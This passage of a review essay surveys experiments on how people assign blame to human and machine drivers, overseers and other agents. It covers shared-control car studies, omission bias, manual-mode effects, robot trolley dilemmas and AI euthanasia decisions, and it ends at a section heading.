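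After each story, participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each party was, from "not blameworthy" to "very blameworthy". In Studies 1 to 3, they also rated how much each had caused the death, from "very little" to "very much". The blame and causation ratings did not differ reliably, so the researchers pooled them, and the ratings for those studies therefore combine blame with causal responsibility. Studies 4 and 5 measured only blame. From Study 2 on, some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer, and the researchers combined these into one rating for the machine.

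### When only the overseer errs

After a bad intervention in Study 1, primary drivers who had chosen correctly received average ratings between 16 and 22, while the overseers who had wrongly overridden them received between 81 and 87. In a statistical model, making the error added 64 points to a driver's rating. Being human added 2, which was not a reliable difference after correcting for the number of tests. Study 2 had similar results.

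In the 2018 version of the paper, Awad and colleagues suggested that machines might fare worse than this, citing earlier research in which people lost trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. But when Hank's software wrongly took control from him, it received about the same rating as Hank did when he wrongly took control from a self-driving car.

Study 2 also included cars with a single driver. A human driving alone who left a clear lane and killed the man scored 84.5, while a human overseer who did the same by overriding the car scored 83.1. For machines, the scores were 80.6 and 78.2. So participants seem to have blamed the overseer for steering into the man, but no more for overriding a partner who was right.

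### When both drivers err

In both Study 1 and Study 2, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine after a missed intervention. The machine's rating depended on whether its partner was a human or another machine. In Study 1, Awad and Levine found that a machine overseer scored 53 when the primary driver was human and 68 when it was a machine. A machine primary driver scored 57 with a human overseer and 68 with a machine overseer. The drivers did the same things in all these stories.

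Humans' ratings showed no comparable reduction. They stayed in the seventies whether a human shared the error with another human, shared it with a machine or made it alone. Two humans sharing a car were rated 73.5 and 74.0. A human paired with a machine was rated 77.7 as the primary driver and 72.7 as the overseer. In Study 2, a human driving alone who failed to swerve was rated 75.7.

Who had the last chance to act also made little difference, and the primary driver's earlier mistake did little to excuse the overseer. Overseers scored about 7 points lower than primary drivers in Study 2, but the difference was under 2 points in Studies 1, 4 and 5.

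It is unclear why people blame the machine less. Awad and colleagues found that people rated humans and machines as equally competent, which counts against the explanation that participants thought the machine a less able driver and expected less of it. People may instead look for a voluntary agent to explain a harm, and blame a machine only when there is no person to blame. That would explain why machines that drive alone or with another machine get higher blame ratings. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people strongly regard AI assistants as tools, yet still see them as sharing responsibility with their user. Active assistants got more credit than blame.

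The discount shrank in the later studies. The human scored about 11 points more than the machine in Study 4 but only 2.6 points more in Study 5, which used a nationally representative sample. The 2.6-point difference is small on a 100-point scale, but it is statistically reliable with 2,000 participants, and Awad and Levine report that it ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups. Both studies used the newspaper format, so the change in sample is a more likely reason for the drop. The median participant was 33 years old in the early studies and 49 in Study 5. When the paper is cited for the claim that the public blames the human, the claim needs the qualification that the average difference was slight among people who resemble the public.

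All five studies also used invented crashes, and the participants knew this. Awad and Levine reply that invented cases mislead mostly about what people would do themselves, and less about how they judge others. They also point to press coverage of the fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. But they accept that emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders influence how people react to a real crash. Each story also states which lane is empty and what will happen if the overseer acts, whereas people judging a real crash often have to guess at both.

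### Which error drew higher ratings

Awad and Levine analysed the two kinds of story separately and did not test whether a bad intervention drew more blame than a missed one. Their published figures allow a rough comparison, which is fair because the same participants rated both. The model for Study 2 pools blame with causal responsibility. The overseer's rating, calculated from its coefficients, is about 79 for a machine and 82 for a human after a bad intervention, and about 51 for a machine and 68 for a human after a missed one.

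The 2018 version by Awad and colleagues lists the average rating in every condition, so the same subtraction works for each type of car. For single-driver cars, the "bad intervention" is a swerve out of a clear lane, and the "missed intervention" is a failure to swerve.

| Who is rated | Bad intervention | Missed intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine overseeing a human, Study 1 | 83.9 | 53.5 | 30.4 |
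| Machine overseeing a human, Study 2 | 78.2 | 48.5 | 29.6 |
| Human overseeing a machine, Study 1 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| Human overseeing a machine, Study 2 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 12.8 |
| Machine overseeing a machine, Study 1 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 12.6 |
| Human overseeing a human, Study 1 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| Human driving alone, Study 2 | 84.5 | 75.7 | 8.8 |
| Machine driving alone, Study 2 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 5.1 |

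(The last column comes from the unrounded averages.)

The bad intervention received the higher rating in every row. For each overseer, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two errors do not overlap. The intervals overlap slightly for the machine driving alone.

The difference is about 30 points for a machine overseeing a human and between 10 and 14 for every other overseer. In the single-driver cars, a machine that fails to swerve also lets a man die by omission, yet it scores 75.6, only about 5 points less than if it had swerved into him. A machine backing up a human scores 48.5 for the same omission. Most of the 30-point difference therefore seems to come from sharing the error with a human rather than from failing to act.

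The comparison is imperfect because a machine driving alone and a machine overseer differ in their role as well as in whether they have a partner. But in Study 1, a machine overseer scored 15 points higher with a machine partner than with a human one, so the partner matters a good deal even when the role stays the same.

For human overseers, the results for the single-driver car suggest a different explanation. The human driving alone scored about 9 points more for swerving into the man than for failing to avoid him, which is most of the 10 to 14 points that separate the two errors for human overseers. That 9-point difference might reflect omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. But the brakes also fail in the missed-intervention stories and not in the others, so participants may have put some of the blame on the brakes. These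 studies can't separate the two effects.

Participants judged the bad intervention more severely than the missed one, but for human overseers the difference was modest, at most about a seventh of the scale. The difference was large only when a machine oversaw a human, as Guardian and automatic brakes do. A manufacturer that cared only about blame would have a reason to make such a machine passive.

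### Dilemmas in which somebody dies either way

In Study 3, there are five men in one lane and one man in the other. In the missed-intervention story, the car is heading for the five men, and neither driver swerves. In the bad-intervention story, the car is heading for the one man, and the overseer swerves into the five.

The difference between the two errors almost disappears in these experiments. A machine overseer's rating is about 39 after a bad intervention and 38 after a missed one. For a human overseer, the ratings are about 38 and 41, so the missed intervention is rated slightly worse. These figures are again calculated from the published coefficients, using pooled ratings.

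This is surprising given the doctrine of doing and allowing. The overseer who swerves into five men endangers people who were safe and kills more people than would otherwise have died, so he can't defend his choice by appealing to either the doctrine or the number of deaths. The overseer who leaves the car on course also lets four more people die than necessary, but he could at least say that he was unwilling to kill the one. If people thought wrongful overrides were much worse than wrongful restraint, this study should have found a large difference.

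However, the ratings are so low that they may not measure blame for the decision well. An overseer who swerved away from one man and killed five received less than half the rating of an overseer who swerved out of an empty lane and killed one. Making the error added only 12 points, compared with 58 in Study 2. Participants may have felt that a driver whose brakes have failed and who is about to kill somebody deserves sympathy whatever he does.

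Study 3 also changed two things at once. The brakes fail in both of its stories, which removes one difference between the errors, and somebody dies whatever the overseer does. Either change could have closed the gap. A study that kept the second lane empty but had the brakes fail in both stories would show how much of the gap in Studies 1 and 2 was due to the brakes.

The difference between humans and machines is also less certain in the dilemmas. In 2018, Awad and colleagues reported no significant effect among 586 participants. The published analysis excludes the people who had rated the car's programmer, leaving 389 participants, and the human now scores about 3.6 points more than the machine after a missed intervention. Awad and Levine count this as a replication, but the support is weak because the effect appears only after that exclusion.

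### A measure on which the overseer always scores 1

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of an agent's responsibility for an outcome. An agent who helped cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what the agent did. An agent who is not a cause scores 0.

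Suppose a candidate wins an election by six votes to five. Each supporter could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by eleven votes to none, five other supporters would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

In the bad-intervention story, Hank stays in the clear lane and the software steers left. If the software had stayed in the lane, the man would have lived. No other change is needed, so *k* is 0 and the software scores 1. In the missed-intervention story, Hank stays in the man's lane and the software leaves him there. If the software had swerved, the man would have lived, again with no other change, so it also scores 1.

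Hank also scores 1 in the missed-intervention story, because changing lanes would have saved the man without the software's help. In the bad-intervention story he scores 0 if overriding means steering left, because the car would then have ended up in the left-hand lane whatever he chose. If overriding meant doing the opposite of Hank's choice, a wrong choice by Hank would have saved the man, so under the formula he would be responsible because he chose correctly. The overseer scores 1 on either reading.

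Ratings of two humans sharing a car follow this pattern fairly closely. After the bad intervention, participants gave the primary driver 21 and the overseer 84, where the formula gives 0 and 1. After the missed intervention, they gave each driver 74, where the formula gives 1 for both. When a machine oversees a human, the formula still gives 1 for both after the missed intervention, but participants gave the human 78 and the machine 53. The formula doesn't take into account what kind of agent made the choice, so it can't produce the machine's lower rating.

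The formula does reduce responsibility when neither driver could have saved the man alone. If the car changed lanes only when both drivers asked it to, and neither did, each would have a responsibility of 1/2. Participants rated a machine somewhat as if it needed Hank's help to save the man, although in the story it could have saved him alone.

The ratings in Study 1 also suggest that people mostly add blame when there is a second wrongdoer, as the example of the onlookers in the bathroom suggests they should. If people had divided a fixed amount of blame between the two drivers, the drivers' ratings would have added up to about the same total after a bad intervention as after a missed one. The total was between 103 and 106 after a bad intervention, whichever kinds of driver were in the car. After a missed intervention, it was 147 for two humans, 136 for two machines and about 130 for the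 mixed pairs. If sharing the error reduced anyone's blame, it was chiefly the machine's.

Chockler and Halpern defined blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it believed before acting. Nora and Tom, the two safety drivers who guessed without looking, each thought there was a one-half chance that the man was in a given lane. Each would be fully responsible if the guess was wrong and not responsible for any death if it was right, so each has a blame of 1/2. This agrees with the view that the two were equally at fault, but it is not independent evidence for that view, because the formula has no term for the difference between acting and not acting. Someone who thinks that difference matters will say that the formula leaves out what is in dispute.

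### Blame for people who could hardly have intervened

Hank always has a real opportunity to save the man. In Study 2, that opportunity made a large difference to his rating. His rating was 33 when he was a passenger in a fully automated car that failed to swerve and he had no way to override it. It was 70 when he had an override and chose not to use it, and the machine's rating fell from 76 to about 60. Human overseers often have an override that they can't use in time, and several experiments have examined how people judge them.

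In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) studied machines that need no supervision but let a person take control. They found that people hold the human more responsible when this option exists, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. According to a summary by Dinerstein (2024) in *The Illusion of Control*, one experiment asked 136 Norwegians about an imagined accident in 2035, in which a fully autonomous car swerves into traffic and badly injures two drivers. Half of them read that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had not chosen. These participants condemned the owner more and considered the manufacturer less liable, but still more liable than the owner.

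The same thing happened in stories about a surgical robot that cut an artery, a program that missed a tumour and a stock-picking program that bankrupted a widow. In another experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. A manual mode led them to see the human as more of a cause of the accident, and to think more about how the human could have prevented it. Dinerstein reports that people reacted this way even if they had read that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake.

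People still want a manual mode, even though having one gives others a reason to blame them. In another of these experiments, most of 97 Americans preferred a car with a manual mode, although it cost 10 percent more and the autonomous mode drove better.

If the owner had no time to take over, he did not miss an intervention. The extra blame must then be a mistake or be for something else, perhaps his earlier choice to let the car drive. Arnestad and colleagues compared their findings with a legal principle that holds people responsible for harm if they freely put themselves in the position that led to it, as a drunk driver does. The comparison is weaker when the car is the safer driver, because letting it drive was then the careful choice.

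*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) examined a driver whose job is to supervise the car. In the study, 250 people each read one of five versions of a story. A car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it reaches a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn, the driver, to take over at once. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn has been watching the road closely. In the other four, Robyn has been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner, or daydreaming about a holiday.

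Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over. But their estimates of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn for the crash. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. They also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when Robyn was less able to respond. In the statistical model, the car scored about 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower than the driver.

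That is a much larger difference than in the stories about Hank, where a machine primary driver scored nearly 60 when its human overseer failed to act. The reason may be that Hank's car detects a man and decides to keep driving toward him, while Robyn's car detects that it can't cope and asks for help. Participants may have thought that Robyn's car did its job by asking.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and that it should pass to the manufacturer when automation itself has reduced that ability. They point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. Many of their participants instead reasoned that Robyn had chosen to use the car, had agreed to supervise it and should have known from the manual what that required. This argument from accepting the job of catching errors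 is reasonable against a driver who starts reading the news, but much weaker against one whose mind wanders, because nobody can be sure of keeping a promise not to let their mind wander.

Few of the 250 participants had much experience of the task they were judging, as 137 had never driven a car with partial automation and another 64 rarely did. The researchers did not tell them how hard it is to supervise such a car, so they could not show whether people would blame Robyn less if they knew. They also left participants to infer from the stories how likely Robyn was to prevent the crash. A harder test would be to tell participants that no driver could have reacted in time.

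*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire-service personnel on driverless ambulances, connects such results to the term "moral crumple zone" in its review of earlier work. M. C. Elish coined the term for a human operator who takes a disproportionate share of the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Robyn fits this description well, but Hank fits it less well because he could have saved the man by changing lanes.

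Overseers may judge themselves differently from how observers judge them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, an alarm sounded, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. The experimenters made every action in the last emergency lead to a crash, then asked participants how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

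People with two, four or six available actions felt about equally responsible, while those with only one felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but in their results they report a significant difference between one option and six.

No participant could have saved the drone in the last emergency, so all of them score 0 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. Their measure of blame better explains how participants felt, because it depends on what the person believed. Someone who picked one of several actions could think that another would have worked, but someone with only one action had little reason to think so.

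The experiment does not show whether observers would have made the same allowance. Its participants rated their own responsibility for an imaginary crash, and a blocked button is a more obvious limit than a few seconds' inattention. Still, limiting people to one action was the only restriction that improved their decisions, and also the only one that made them feel less responsible. An employer who wants an overseer to perform well and feel accountable may not be able to get both from the same design.

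### Studies in which the machine got more blame

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. Awad also worked on the shared-control experiments, so the contrast is not due to rival research groups.

The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317. Each participant read several stories about a crash, all with a human driver or all with a machine driver, and rated how much the driver was to blame and how much the driver caused the crash. Both studies included simple situations and complex ones that demanded more skill. The second also included novel situations that a driver would rarely have met, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

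Human and machine drivers both received the most blame for mistakes in simple situations. In the second study, ratings summed over five stories averaged 367 for simple situations, 306 for novel ones and 234 for complex ones. Machines received more blame than humans overall, though the difference for simple situations was inconclusive. People were not more lenient toward machines in novel situations, which are hard for software, although the researchers had expected them to be.

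Expecting a machine to make mistakes does not seem to make people blame it less. Participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving than when a human was, but they still blamed the machine more. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which fits that explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in blame.

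These stories differ from the shared-control stories mainly in having one driver and no overseer, so a participant who read about a machine had no human driver to blame instead. In the shared-control stories, participants rated both a human and a machine for the same death, and the machine's rating fell when the human had also erred. The two sets of results are compatible because people can be strict with a machine that drives alone and lenient with one that has a human partner.

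The absence of a partner explains why the machine's blame was not reduced, but not why it was blamed more than a human. In Study 2 of the shared-control experiments, a machine driving alone and a human driving alone were rated almost identically for failing to swerve, at 75.6 and 75.7. The human was rated slightly higher for swerving into the man. The kind of mistake may explain why the ratings were so similar. Hank and the robocar deliberately and inexplicably choose to kill someone when the next lane is empty, which may leave little room to judge one more harshly than the other. Franklin and colleagues used a wider range of more ordinary mistakes. A human–robot asymmetry reported in other experiments, in which the kind of agent affects judgments of acting and not acting differently, could also contribute.

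In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) more recently ran four studies set in an office instead of a car, with about 1,800 participants in total. Each study described a two-member team in a bank's loan department, made up of a human and either another human or an AI system. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault.

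Participants held the human between 7 and 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI system. They did this whether they judged someone else or imagined being the human themselves, so the effect outweighed the usual wish to avoid blame. It seemed to depend on how much autonomy they thought the partner had. People saw the AI system as working within limits that others had set, so they looked to the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. How much of a mind they thought the AI system had did not explain the result.

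These findings support the idea that people turn to the human when a mixed team fails, but they parallel the driving studies rather than replicate them. The researchers did not preregister the loan studies, and neither team member had the job of overseeing the other. In the car experiments, pairing a human with a machine lowered the machine's rating and left the human's almost unchanged. A human overseer who missed an error scored 73 when the primary driver was a machine and 74 when it was a human. In the loan office, the human's rating rose. The facts about the loan decision were ambiguous, so participants had to work out who was probably at fault, whereas the stories about Hank made it clear that both drivers were.

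## Experiments that vary the act, the role and the kind of agent

The two errors in the shared-control experiments differ in several ways, so it is unclear why participants rated a human overseer 10 to 14 points higher for a bad intervention than for a missed one. Other experiments change fewer things at once. Some compare a harmful act with a harmful failure to act, some vary what a person's role requires, and some replace the person with a machine.

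### How much worse an act seems than an omission

People tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful omission. The term "omission bias" implies that this tendency is a mistake, which defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would deny, but researchers can measure it without settling that dispute. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of *g* = 0.45 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made their own decisions.

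The statistic *g* is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Blame ratings on a 100-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so *g* = 0.45 would be a gap of 13 or 14 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, and one random person reads about the act and another about the omission, the first will judge more harshly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54 and 71 percent. The effect is therefore clear in averages, but many people judge an omission more harshly than others judge the act.

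The average gap of 13 or 14 points is close to the gap between the two errors for human overseers in shared cars, so ordinary omission bias could explain most of the gap in shared cars. It could not explain the gap of about 30 points for a machine that oversees a human. The average may be somewhat too high, because journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones. Yeung and colleagues ran several tests for publication bias and got mixed results, though the effect survived most of their corrections.

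Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, ran a 1991 experiment again with 313 Americans. In one story, John West is about to play a much better player, Ivan Lendl, in the final of a club tennis tournament. The two have dinner at the club the night before, and John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house dressing contains it. In the omission version, Ivan orders the house dressing and John says nothing. In one act version, Ivan orders Italian dressing and John persuades him to switch to the house dressing. In the other, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. Ivan gets a stomach ache in all three versions.

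John is a kind of malicious overseer who either overturns a sound decision by talking Ivan out of the Italian dressing or lets a bad one stand by keeping quiet. Participants rated John's acts as more immoral than his silence (*d* = 0.45, a statistic nearly identical to *g*) and awarded Ivan more compensation when he acted (*d* = 0.53). These figures pool the two act versions, so they don't isolate the one in which John overturns a choice Ivan had already made.

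In the other story, Ellen sees a driver from her town cause a car crash and wants to protect that driver. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or tells them nothing. The effects were similar, at 0.47 for immorality and 0.40 for compensation. But only the false report involves a lie, so some of the difference may be a reaction to the lie.

Critics of the 1991 experiment had suspected that the effect appeared only because the same people read every version and compared them. In the replication, each participant read only one version of each story and the effect still appeared, which largely rules out that explanation.

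It is less clear how far the result applies to overseers, because John and Ellen both want somebody to suffer. Participants thought the harm was more intentional when John or Ellen acted (*d* = 0.28 and 0.58), although the characters' motives were the same in each version. People may doubt that someone who merely keeps quiet meant the harm. If that doubt causes part of the effect, that part should disappear when nobody means any harm, as when a safety driver misjudges which lane a pedestrian is in.

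### Fines for those who act and those who don't repair

In most of this research, people read a story and give a rating, with no money at stake. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, had people play a game for real money. The main experiment had 210 players in groups of five. In each round, one player could press a red button to gain 40 units of game money, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then press a green button that gave the victim the money back, at a cost of 40 units between them. If neither did, a bystander could propose fines for the red player, the green players or both. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and the victim split the cost of imposing them.

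A green player who does nothing resembles an overseer who lets a bad decision stand, except that the green player would have to pay to step in. After a harm, bystanders proposed to punish only the act 15 percent of the time, only the omissions 5 percent, both 35 percent and neither 45 percent. The percentages were nearly the same in a second version of the game, in which harm required two red players and one idle green player. In both versions, roughly three-quarters of the proposals to punish anyone included the players who had failed to help. Handfield and colleagues had expected far less punishment of omissions.

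The game compares two wrongdoers in the same event, so it bears on how people treat the primary decision-maker and the overseer after a missed intervention. It suggests that people are a little more lenient with the overseer, but usually punish him too if they punish anyone. It can't show whether they would punish a bad intervention more than a missed one, because no player could override a sound decision.

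The researchers also asked whether people punish acts more because it is cheaper. When one person drops litter on a beach, everyone nearby fails to pick it up, so punishing the act takes fewer fines than punishing the omissions. Bystanders in the game did spend about half a unit less on punishing a player who shared responsibility with another player of the same kind. But they spent about 1.1 units more on punishing an act than an omission, so cost can't be the main reason. Cost would matter even less with a driver and a single overseer, since punishing either one takes one fine.

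After the game, 51 percent of players said it was fairer to punish the act than the omission, 30 percent thought the two equally fair, and 19 percent thought it fairer to punish the omission. In the statistical model, players who most strongly favoured punishing the act would spend 2.6 units more on punishing it than on punishing the omission, compared with 0.6 units more for players who thought the two equally fair. Players gave these opinions after handing out fines, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people punish an omission when they think it broke a rule. If so, the size of omission bias should depend on what the person's position required.

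### When the position requires action

If a plant dies because nobody watered it, people blame the person who had promised to water it, even though everyone else also failed to. Handfield and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate earlier findings that people more readily see an omission as a cause when it breaks a rule. They also note that the criminal law punishes harmful omissions only in narrow circumstances, often where the defendant had a particular relationship to the victim. An overseer has, in effect, promised to step in when needed. John has no comparable duty to inspect Ivan's salad dressing, so people would probably judge a safety driver who fails to act less leniently than they judge characters like John.

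There is little direct evidence that a duty to act reduces omission bias, and no reliable estimate of how much it does so. Yeung and colleagues found signs that responsibility attached to a role changes the size of the bias, but only after they had compensated for the small number of studies, and the results varied between statistical models.

A study of drone strikes suggests that a role can even reverse the gap. In the three surveys in *AI in the Sky* (2019), a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. According to Gall and Stanton's summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024), participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike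 than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision. The researchers suggested that people are less inclined to see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command.

Cancelling the strike can be seen as either inaction or intervention. If it is inaction, the result could mean that people judge inaction more severely when a job calls for action. But if a commander has already approved the strike and it will go ahead unless the pilot stops it, the pilot who cancels is overriding someone else's decision. In that case, participants were harsher on the overseer who intervened, even though he had spared a child. The right reading depends on what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. The same ambiguity affects any overseer whose approval a system needs before it proceeds, because the overseer can stop the system by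 doing nothing.

Seniority may matter too. Gall and Stanton cite a study in which a boss and an employee carried out a company strategy together, and people blamed the boss significantly more for the outcome. A driving instructor who misses a pupil's error might similarly get more of the blame than a co-pilot who misses an equal's. In Gall and Stanton's own experiment, 31 people guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire while an AI teammate recommended routes, which they could accept, reject or ignore. The teammate's false alarm and miss rates were both 10 percent, and it wore one, two or three stars to show its military rank. Participants took more of the blame for failures when the teammate was a human-looking subordinate. This fits the idea that people in charge feel answerable for those below them, but the sample was small and rank was shown only by stars drawn on a shirt.

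An overseer might also regret one error more than the other. Earlier research found that people expect to feel worse about a bad outcome when it results from something they did. Jamison and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction: participants thought that John and Ellen would regret their silence slightly more than their acts. This is weak evidence about overseers. Participants were asked whether John "regrets his behavior", and a man who wanted to win might regret not having done more to win. They also attributed less regret to people whose conduct they considered more immoral, so the difference may simply reflect their harsher judgment of the acts.

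### Robots that refuse to intervene

The human–robot asymmetry comes from stories in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported that people blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing, and a robot more for refusing. Malle and Scheutz tested the finding in three further experiments, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). In their story, a repairman or a "state-of-the-art repair robot" in a coal mine notices that a train has lost its brakes and will kill the four miners on board. Switching it to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there.

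The first experiment had 633 participants, some of whom saw pictures of a mechanical-looking robot and others of a humanoid one. The asymmetry appeared for the mechanical robot but not for the humanoid robot or an artificial intelligence without a body, both of which people judged much as they judged the repairman. It also disappeared when the text described the action as directing the train towards the single miner instead of as switching it to a side track. The second experiment, with 941 participants, found no significant asymmetry.

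The third experiment had 423 participants and a slightly different story, in which the agent could stop the train by opening a chute. The asymmetry returned, but weakly. Without pictures, the reported significance level was 0.031, but that is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. With pictures, it was 0.08. An effect that depends on the wording of one phrase and the look of one drawing is a weak basis for predicting how the public will treat real machines.

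Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) provide firmer support in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. They ran the switch story in Japan with 503 participants and the chute story in Japan and the United States with 1,134. In both experiments, participants blamed the robot more than the human for not intervening, but blamed the two about equally for intervening. In the second experiment, the difference in blame for not intervening was larger in Japan (*d* = 0.42) than in the United States (*d* = 0.24), where it was not statistically significant by itself. The paper also cites a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which the asymmetry averaged *d* = 0.25. This effect is small, and much of the support comes from the same group of researchers.

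Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, got a different result. Their first experiment gave 195 undergraduates the classic trolley story, with either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" at the switch. Participants blamed the program about 12 points more than the worker, but whether the agent had acted made no difference to the blame either one received. In the second experiment's story, the agent could push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Participants blamed pushing about 15 points more than not pushing, and the type of agent made no difference. A third experiment gave both stories to 236 other students.

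These are the average blame ratings from the experiments, on sliding scales from no blame to the most blame possible. The rows for Malle and Scheutz leave out the humanoid robot, the bodiless AI and the wording that removed the effect. Their second experiment is missing because only differences between its ratings are available.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does not act | Machine acts | Machine does not act |
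|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz 1, switch | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz 3, chute, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz 3, chute, with picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues 1, switch | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues 2, chute | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues 1, switch | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
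| Zhang and colleagues 2, footbridge | 52.3 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues 3, switch | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues 3, footbridge | 62.0 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 38.9 |

Participants blamed humans more for acting than for not acting in eight of the nine rows. Blame for machines followed no steady pattern, and the original claim that people blame robots more for refusing than for acting holds in only two rows. A weaker claim, that acting adds more to a human's blame than to a machine's, holds in seven, although several of those differences could be due to chance.

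The studies that support the asymmetry differ on where it comes from. In Malle and Scheutz's experiments, it comes mostly from people blaming a robot less than a human for acting, whereas in those by Komatsu and colleagues, it comes from people blaming a robot more than a human for not acting. This may be because the researchers counted different participants. Komatsu and colleagues excluded people who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, who made up 151 of the 703 participants in the robot versions of their second experiment. Such people often set the blame scale to zero. If all 151 had done so, including them would lower the robot's average to about 33 for acting and 19 for not acting, compared with 41 and 14 for the human. The robot's lower blame for acting would then account for the larger part of the effect, as in Malle and Scheutz's experiments.

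Many people refuse to blame a robot at all. Gall and Stanton report that in the drone surveys, 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about an artificial intelligence, but only 51 percent were comfortable making them about an autonomous drone. A low average blame rating for a machine can therefore mean that everyone blames it a little, or that half the participants blame it as they would a person and the rest think the question makes no sense.

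The asymmetry also concerns blame more than wrongness. When Malle and Scheutz asked separately whether the decision was morally wrong, they found no reliable asymmetry. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarize later research as showing that people impose the same norms on humans and artificial agents when asked how each should decide. Japanese participants in the chute story were an exception, as 51 percent would permit the robot to intervene and only 40 percent would permit the human to do so.

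### An AI doctor that withdraws treatment

The mine stories suggest that people want machines to step in, but a set of hospital stories suggests the opposite. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments, mostly about unconscious patients, with 5,837 participants. Participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support.

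So in the hospital, people held the AI to a stricter standard only when it changed the course of events. The difference also disappeared when the doctor ended the patient's life actively, for example with a lethal injection or by removing a respirator at the patient's demand, which doesn't fit a general distrust of machines that act. Laakasuo and colleagues think the patient's autonomy matters here. If a patient has asked to die, the doctor carries out the patient's decision, whereas somebody has to decide for an unconscious patient. Participants' doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the difference.

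The gap persisted whether the AI made the final decision or only recommended it. If that holds in other settings, a manufacturer would not avoid public suspicion by making its machines advise people instead of overriding them. However, these experiments measured approval of a contested decision, and neither doctor had clearly made a mistake.

### From sacrifices to plain errors

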